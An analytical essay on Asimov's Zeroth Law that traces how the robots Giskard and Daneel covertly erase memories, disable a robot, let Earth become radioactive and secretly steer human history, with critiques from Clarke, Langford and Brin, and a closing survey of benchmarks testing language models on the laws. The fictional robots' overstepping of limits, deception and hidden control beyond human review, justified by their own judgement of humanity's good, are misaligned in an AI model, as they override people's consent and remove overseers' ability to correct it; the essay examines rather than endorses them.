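In a simple sense, the Zeroth Law follows from the First. If injuring humanity just means injuring its members, the First Law already forbids it. But a rule derived this way could not make exceptions to the First Law, so it could never permit a robot to hurt someone. Daneel's law makes such exceptions, so it must come partly from somewhere else.

A robot's permission to harm one person to save many might come from the way robots compare harms. Asimov's robots often choose the action that harms fewer people, and in one story that Clarke quotes, a character asks what a robot should do if harming one person would save two others, or three billion. If robots count this way, the ordinary First Law might already let Daneel hurt one plotter to save the population of Earth. The First Law in *Robots and Empire* is stricter. A robot must protect the person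 in front of it even if all of humanity is at risk, which is why the robots feel so helpless, so the Zeroth Law partly restores a freedom that robots in other stories already had.

Daneel cannot reach the Zeroth Law just by counting harms to individuals. Suppose everyone now alive could have a long and pleasant life, but nobody would ever have another child. A robot could prevent this by injuring one man. If it counted only harms to living people, it would weigh one injury against perhaps none and leave him alone. Baley's tapestry, which includes future lives, would end. The robot has a reason to injure the man only if it also believes that the continuation of humanity matters in itself.

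Daneel adds the belief that humanity as a whole is more important than a single human being. He took it from Baley, and no engineer built it into him. Nor does it follow from the Solarians' redefinition of "human", which changed which people the First Law covers but did not rank anything above them. At most, Daneel learned from Solaria that the laws could be changed.

Baley's speech is also weak support for so large a step. He was asking Daneel to accept a death that nobody could prevent, and Daneel uses his words to justify harm that a robot could choose not to cause. Fandomania draws a very different lesson from the same image, that people should take care not to cut threads out of the tapestry. Even if Baley was ordering Daneel to keep the whole in mind, an order falls under the Second Law and could not authorise a breach of the First. Daneel's conclusion may still be right, and many people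 would agree that one death is better than the end of the human race, but they would be relying on their own moral judgement, as he is.

### Can a robot point to humanity?

Vasilia attacks the new law as soon as she hears it. She argues that a robot can injure a particular person, or avoid doing so, and understand what has happened, but that humanity is only an abstraction. "Can you point to humanity?" she asks Daneel. She also asks whether he can see an injury to it.

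Clarke thinks Baley's image leaves this unclear, because "humanity" could mean all individual people or something separate from them, as the state is separate from its citizens. Vasilia's challenge is easier to meet if it means individual people. A plague that killed half of Earth's population would obviously injure humanity, and a robot could point to the dead as evidence. It is much harder to say whether humanity suffers when its people become too comfortable, or when one civilisation replaces another.

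Giskard, who is on Daneel's side, worries instead that the First Law deals with "specific individuals and certainties", while the Zeroth deals with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke replies that Asimov is pretending for the moment that harm to individuals involves no probabilities. Clarke is right, since even the robots that stayed in their seats in "Little Lost Robot" were guessing what would happen if they moved. But he accepts that harm to groups is far harder to estimate.

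Some invented numbers show how much harder. Suppose a robot counts a death it causes as one and a half deaths, and is deciding whether to kill a man who may be about to kill two others. If *p* is the chance that he will do it, the robot acts when

2 × *p* > 1.5, which means *p* > 0.75.

It has to be fairly sure. Now suppose the man may be about to wipe out Earth's eight billion people. The robot acts when

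8,000,000,000 × *p* > 1.5, which means *p* is more than about 1 in 5.3 billion.

Almost any suspicion that a man threatened humanity would be enough to justify harming him. To spare an innocent man, the robot would have to distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance that he was a threat from a one-in-ten-billion chance, and nothing it could learn about him would be that precise. A robot could demand much better evidence before it acted, but the Zeroth Law sets no standard for how much better.

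Another passage in the novel goes further, suggesting that weighing one person against humanity is so difficult that it casts doubt on whether the laws themselves are valid. Once a robot has to consider humanity in the abstract, the Laws of Robotics start to merge with the "Laws of Humanics", the robots' name for laws that would govern human behaviour, and those "may not even exist". A robot would need a science of how whole populations behave to know what will harm humanity, and nobody in Daneel's time has one.

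Daneel answers Vasilia later, drawing on Giskard's telepathy. Giskard can detect "the hum of the mental activity of Earth's human population" as a whole. Daneel asks whether one could imagine a similar hum from all the people in the galaxy, which would make humanity something you can point to after all.

Clarke takes this as a sign that robots who learn to reason about abstractions will also learn sophistry. That is a little unfair, because the hum answers half of Vasilia's challenge. It gives Giskard a direct experience of a whole population, though he has heard only Earth's and Daneel has heard nothing. It helps much less with the other half, recognising an injury. Giskard would presumably notice if the hum grew fainter because millions of people had died. But Baley's tapestry also includes the people of the future, who make no sound yet, and a decision that will ruin their lives might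 not change the hum when it is made.

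## Acting on the Zeroth Law and steering human history

Giskard began interfering in human affairs about two centuries before Daneel stated the Zeroth Law. His first large intervention explains Jander's mysterious breakdown in *The Robots of Dawn*.

### Who stopped Jander

The first culprit Baley identifies, Kelden Amadiro, had secretly questioned Jander over a video link but did not destroy him. Amadiro, the head of Aurora's Robotics Institute, wants Aurora alone to colonise the galaxy, using humaniform robots. Only Fastolfe can build them, so Amadiro hoped to work out the design by questioning Jander while Gladia was out on long walks with an admirer. He gives himself away by knowing that Gladia thought of Jander as her husband. The idea would hardly occur to an Auroran, and only Jander could have told him. When Baley suggests that the questioning may have destroyed the robot by accident,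 Amadiro snaps that his tests were harmless, which amounts to admitting them. He then has to accept a compromise that gives Earth a share in settling the galaxy.

Amadiro was right that his tests did no damage. Baley later confronts Giskard in private, and Giskard admits that he can read minds. Vasilia unknowingly gave him the ability when she was a child and experimented on him. Giskard took the theory of Jander's brain from Fastolfe's mind and used it to shut Jander down before Amadiro could learn how to copy him. Fastolfe sincerely but wrongly believed that only he could have done it. Giskard lets Baley remember all this, but adjusts his mind so that he can never tell anyone.

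The First Law does not protect robots, so Giskard could destroy Jander without directly breaking it. But doing so hurt Gladia, who lost the companion she loved, and Fastolfe, who came under suspicion. Giskard accepted these harms to influence which people would settle the galaxy, long before he had a law about humanity as a whole.

### Vasilia forgets

In *Robots and Empire*, Vasilia realises that Giskard is telepathic and accuses him of it, and he makes her forget. Clarke reconstructs the reasoning that would permit this. People would be alarmed to learn that a robot can read minds, so the robot may remove the knowledge to keep them from harm.

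That argument would justify hiding almost anything frightening. The mind-reading Herbie could only tell comforting lies, and Calvin found him out, but Giskard can prevent anyone from doing the same to him. Vasilia, a roboticist who had known Giskard since her childhood, was unusually well placed to judge whether he could be trusted with his powers. With Baley long dead, only Daneel now knows about them.

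### Three Mile Island

Amadiro has not forgiven Earth. He and his ambitious apprentice, Levular Mandamus, plan to destroy its population with a "nuclear intensifier", which speeds up the natural radioactive decay in the planet's crust until the surface becomes deadly. Daneel and Giskard find the two men at Three Mile Island, the nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

The First Law forbids the robots to attack Amadiro. After Amadiro admits the plan, Giskard acts on the Zeroth Law and alters Amadiro's brain. Giskard is weighing one confessed plotter against the population of a planet, which is about as clear a case as the new law could offer, but the strain still endangers his own brain.

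The robots face a much harder case once they are alone with Mandamus. Amadiro wanted the radiation to rise within a few years, but Mandamus says he meant to spread the rise over many decades, which would give people time to leave. Giskard could stop him, but lets him go ahead and then erases Mandamus's memory of having done so.

Giskard has come to believe that humanity should abandon Earth, which the Settlers revere as their mother-world. He predicts that having to leave will restore people's vigour, and that the Settlers will spread until their governments unite in a Galactic Empire. But he has broken the First Law for a benefit he cannot be sure of, and the stress destroys his brain. Before he dies, he passes his telepathic powers to Daneel.

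Asimov made the poisoning slow to fix a problem in his first novel, *Pebble in the Sky* (1950). The novel takes place on a mostly radioactive future Earth, apparently because of a nuclear war centuries earlier. Critics had pointed out that a war that left so much radiation for so long would have killed everyone at the time. Giskard's decision gives the radiation a cause that people could survive.

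### A probability that Giskard cannot estimate

Some invented numbers, purely as an illustration, show what the decision depends on. Suppose that the radiation will certainly do 10 units of harm through illness, upheaval and the loss of a home. If Giskard is right about the effect of leaving Earth, humanity gains 100. If he is wrong, and the colonies drift apart and fight, it loses another 50. Let *p* be the chance that he is right. Letting Mandamus go ahead is better on average if

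100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) − 10 > 0, which means *p* > 0.4.

Humanity can expect to gain 15 if *p* is 0.5 and to lose 15 if it is 0.3. Giskard would therefore need to know which value of *p* is closer to the truth, but he is forecasting the behaviour of whole civilisations over thousands of years without psychohistory.

The size of the gain is also a guess. If it were 1,000 instead of 100, Giskard would need only about a 6 per cent chance of being right. A robot that expects a large enough future gain can therefore justify a great deal of harm in the present.

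The numbers may also help explain Giskard's death. The harm to Earth is certain, so the First Law opposes the plan at full strength, while the Zeroth Law supports it only as strongly as Giskard believes his forecast. When the Laws balance like this, Fastolfe's modern robots would choose at random and move on. Giskard is an older model, and although he manages to choose, he cannot stop questioning his choice.

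His reasoning also overlooks an alternative, and a better estimate of *p* would not fix that. People had been leaving Earth for nearly two centuries. Giskard could have stopped the machine and kept encouraging them to leave, perhaps by slightly adjusting the minds of a few leaders. To justify the radiation, he would have to show that it was better than this milder plan, not just better than everyone staying on Earth.

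### From the Settlers to the Foundation

Asimov lets the forecast come true, and the Settlers' descendants establish a Galactic Empire with quadrillions of people and hardly any robots. Daneel survives in secret, designing himself a new brain whenever the old one wears out.

In *Foundation and Earth*, Golan Trevize reaches Earth after the Empire has fallen and finds it too radioactive to support life. Daneel, who is living inside the Moon, tells him that he has been guiding humanity since Baley's time. He arranged for some of Earth's last people to move to a planet of the star Alpha Centauri, where Trevize has just met their descendants, a small community on the planet's only island. Because human beings were so quarrelsome and attached to their own worlds, he also brought about psychohistory and Gaia. Since the 1940s, readers had known psychohistory as the achievement of a human mathematician,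 Hari Seldon.

Trevize asks how the robots decide what injures humanity as a whole. Daneel replies that the Zeroth Law was the answer in theory, but "in practice, we could never decide." He says that robots can judge an injury to a person, but that humanity is an abstraction.

This is Vasilia's objection, which Daneel had once tried to answer by pointing to the hum of Earth's minds. He has since inherited Giskard's powers and had thousands of years to use them, but sensing people's minds evidently did not tell him what was good for them all.

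### Gaia and Trevize

Daneel could use psychohistory to try to predict how an action would affect a large population, but he would still have to judge whether the effect counted as an injury. Gaia was meant to help with that judgment. The planet's shared mind lives by a rule modelled on the First Law, that Gaia may not harm life or allow life to come to harm. If the whole galaxy became one such mind, called Galaxia, humanity would be a single being that a robot could identify and that would know when it had been hurt.

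Before creating Galaxia, Daneel has to decide whether merging everyone into one mind would injure humanity. Trevize, who prizes his independence, has good reason to fear that it would. Daneel cannot use the Zeroth Law to settle this, because he finds it too vague to apply.

Daneel therefore needs a human being to choose. In *Foundation's Edge*, that person is Trevize, who has a gift for reaching the right conclusion on too little evidence. He can choose a galaxy led by the First Foundation, which has the stronger technology; one led by the Second Foundation, a hidden elite that keeps Seldon's plan on course; or Galaxia. He chooses Galaxia without knowing why.

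At the end of *Foundation and Earth*, Trevize finds a reason for choosing Galaxia. Intelligent life from outside the galaxy may attack some day, and a divided humanity would struggle to resist. This differs from Daneel's argument, which was about wars among humans.

Daneel's brain is failing and has become too fragile for him to replace again, so he proposes to merge his mind with that of Fallom, a Solarian child who has travelled with Trevize, to gain time to oversee the building of Galaxia. This would use one child for the benefit of humanity, and Fallom is hardly old enough to agree to it. In the uneasy ending, Trevize remarks that there should be enough time as long as the enemy is not already among them, and then notices Fallom's strange, unreadable gaze.

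### The end and the means

The British writer David Langford reviewed *Robots and Empire* in the magazine *White Dwarf* in January 1987. He thought the Zeroth Law amounted roughly to "the end justifies the means", and complained that Asimov did not seem even slightly worried by this.

One answer is that Asimov kills Giskard for acting on the law, and has Daneel admit in the next novel that it never worked. Langford had reviewed that novel a month earlier, so he presumably knew about the admission. Giskard's death is a weaker answer than it seems, because he is destroyed by uncertainty about the result. Had he been sure that humanity would benefit, he might well have survived, although the people of Earth would still have lost their planet. Asimov worries much less about the means than about whether the end will come about, and nobody in the novel asks the people of Earth what they want.

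Clarke discusses this neglect of human consent. He argues that humans allowed robots a limited independence under the original laws, but that after 1985 robots were more likely to treat humans as a parent treats children. Daneel and Giskard adopt the Zeroth Law partly because they think they can handle the problems it raises better than anyone else. They conclude that it is not enough to choose among human beings, and that "we must be able to shape" them. The humans in *Robots and Empire* seem to Clarke more like the robots' playthings, and he sees a robot takeover in the novels that would not need force.

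He adds that when life holds no more challenges, people become "placid, comfortable, and unmoving". Giskard shares this fear, since he lets Earth become radioactive partly to make people vigorous again. Unlike the Spacers' robots, the robots also leave the Empire's citizens to do their own work. Clarke grants that Asimov does not present robot rule as an inevitable result of the Zeroth Law.

His objection is harder to answer on accountability. Clarke points out, in discussing how robots might supervise one another, that in a democracy even the most senior authority must be open to being reviewed and overruled. Nobody can overrule Daneel, because almost nobody knows that he exists. Daneel's doubts do him credit, but for thousands of years only he can act on them.

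The novelist David Brin makes a related criticism in *Building on Isaac Asimov’s Foundation* (Bear, Benford and Brin, 1997), a discussion of the series by writers whom the Asimov estate had authorised to continue it. Brin argues that the Three Laws are useless for controlling robots once they are "smart enough to be lawyers", because they will interpret the laws however they like. In his view, the Zeroth Law lets them do anything they can persuade themselves is good for humanity in the long run.

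Giskard's death is the best evidence that robots cannot interpret the laws however they like. If they could, he would have found a reading that let him live. But this restraint destroys the robot with the strongest doubts and leaves in charge Daneel, who can live with his. By the time Trevize meets him, Daneel has intervened for thousands of years on the authority of a law that he says he could never apply.

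Brin is equally suspicious of the choice that Daneel leaves to Trevize. Joseph Miller, who moderated the discussion, found it interesting that the final decision had to be a human's. Brin replied that the robots had brought Trevize up to believe he was always right, so that he would order them to do what they had already decided. Such an order would be useful because the older laws still trouble a robot that follows the Zeroth Law, and a human command would at least satisfy the Second.

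In *Foundation and Earth*, Daneel has manoeuvred Trevize into making the choice, but has not influenced the choice itself. Brin can reply that readers have only the robot's word for this. As an author of sequels, he felt bound by the events in Asimov's books, but not by everything the characters say about them. Asimov's novels neither confirm nor rule out the upbringing Brin invented for Trevize. Even if Daneel is telling the truth, he and his allies arranged for Trevize to be the judge and gave him only three options, which falls well short of human control.

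Brin thought that Asimov noticed the faults in his solutions. An exceptional individual could upset Seldon's predictions, so Asimov brought in the Second Foundation to correct them. But a secret elite might become a permanent ruling class. Robots could not found a dynasty because they have no children, but they would still be managing humans. Gaia would raise humanity above its robot managers, but people would lose individual freedom. Brin was sure that Asimov would have added another layer had he lived. If Brin is right, Asimov worried more about his robots' power than Langford allowed, though he usually dealt with the worry in a later book.

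### What Asimov thought

In an October 1976 interview, published as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov* (Ingersoll, 1987), Asimov sounded more willing to see machines take over than Daneel's actions suggest. He trusted engineers to build in safeguards, but once machines were intelligent enough to replace us, he said, "I think they should." He pointed out that one species had often replaced another during evolution, and he did not believe that *Homo sapiens* had a divine right to the top position. He thought humans were looking after the Earth so badly that the sooner something replaced them, the better for other forms of life.

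In the later novels, Daneel never tries to replace humanity. He spends thousands of years trying to keep it safe, and he wants a human to make the most important decision. This makes the novels hard to read as a fictional version of the opinion Asimov gave in the interview. In the same interview, Asimov also warned against assuming that a story's point is what its author believes. He gave "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" as an example, where he had brought back the menacing robot because he could see no other way to write an ultimate robot story. When indignant readers wrote to complain, he told them that he had thought of a dramatic story and was not going to let his beliefs get in the way.

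The interview came seven years before *The Robots of Dawn*, so it cannot show what he thought of the Zeroth Law. But in an answer he added for publication, he wrote that by the 1980s he had decided psychohistory would get nowhere unless human thinking and societies changed fundamentally. He had therefore begun to explore different social systems, including Gaia, and he counted the two robot novels of the 1980s as part of that work. This suggests he was exploring rule by hidden robots, as he explored Gaia, without necessarily recommending either.

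### Three laws or four in AI models

Researchers have since given both sets of laws to language models as written rules. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, on dilemmas based on six works, including "Runaround". The model judged whether possible actions broke the rules. On 189 actions about which three human raters all agreed, it matched them 91.0% of the time with either three laws or four. Without rules it matched them 79.4% of the time, but it was answering a vaguer question, whether the action was desirable. When prompted to swap good and bad, it scored 70.9% with three laws and 72.5% with four, a difference of three actions.

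*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 85.1% with the three laws and 83.6% with no rules on a broader test. With the four laws, the model got five of seven driving situations right. The paper lists no three-law score for those situations.

In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) trained a small Qwen model in a way that tends to corrupt a model's behaviour, but had it check its own answers during training and steered it away from those it judged unethical. He found that adding the Zeroth Law to the original three made a "negligible" difference to the results. The two sets of laws conflict mainly when protecting humanity means harming someone, and none of the tests isolates such cases.
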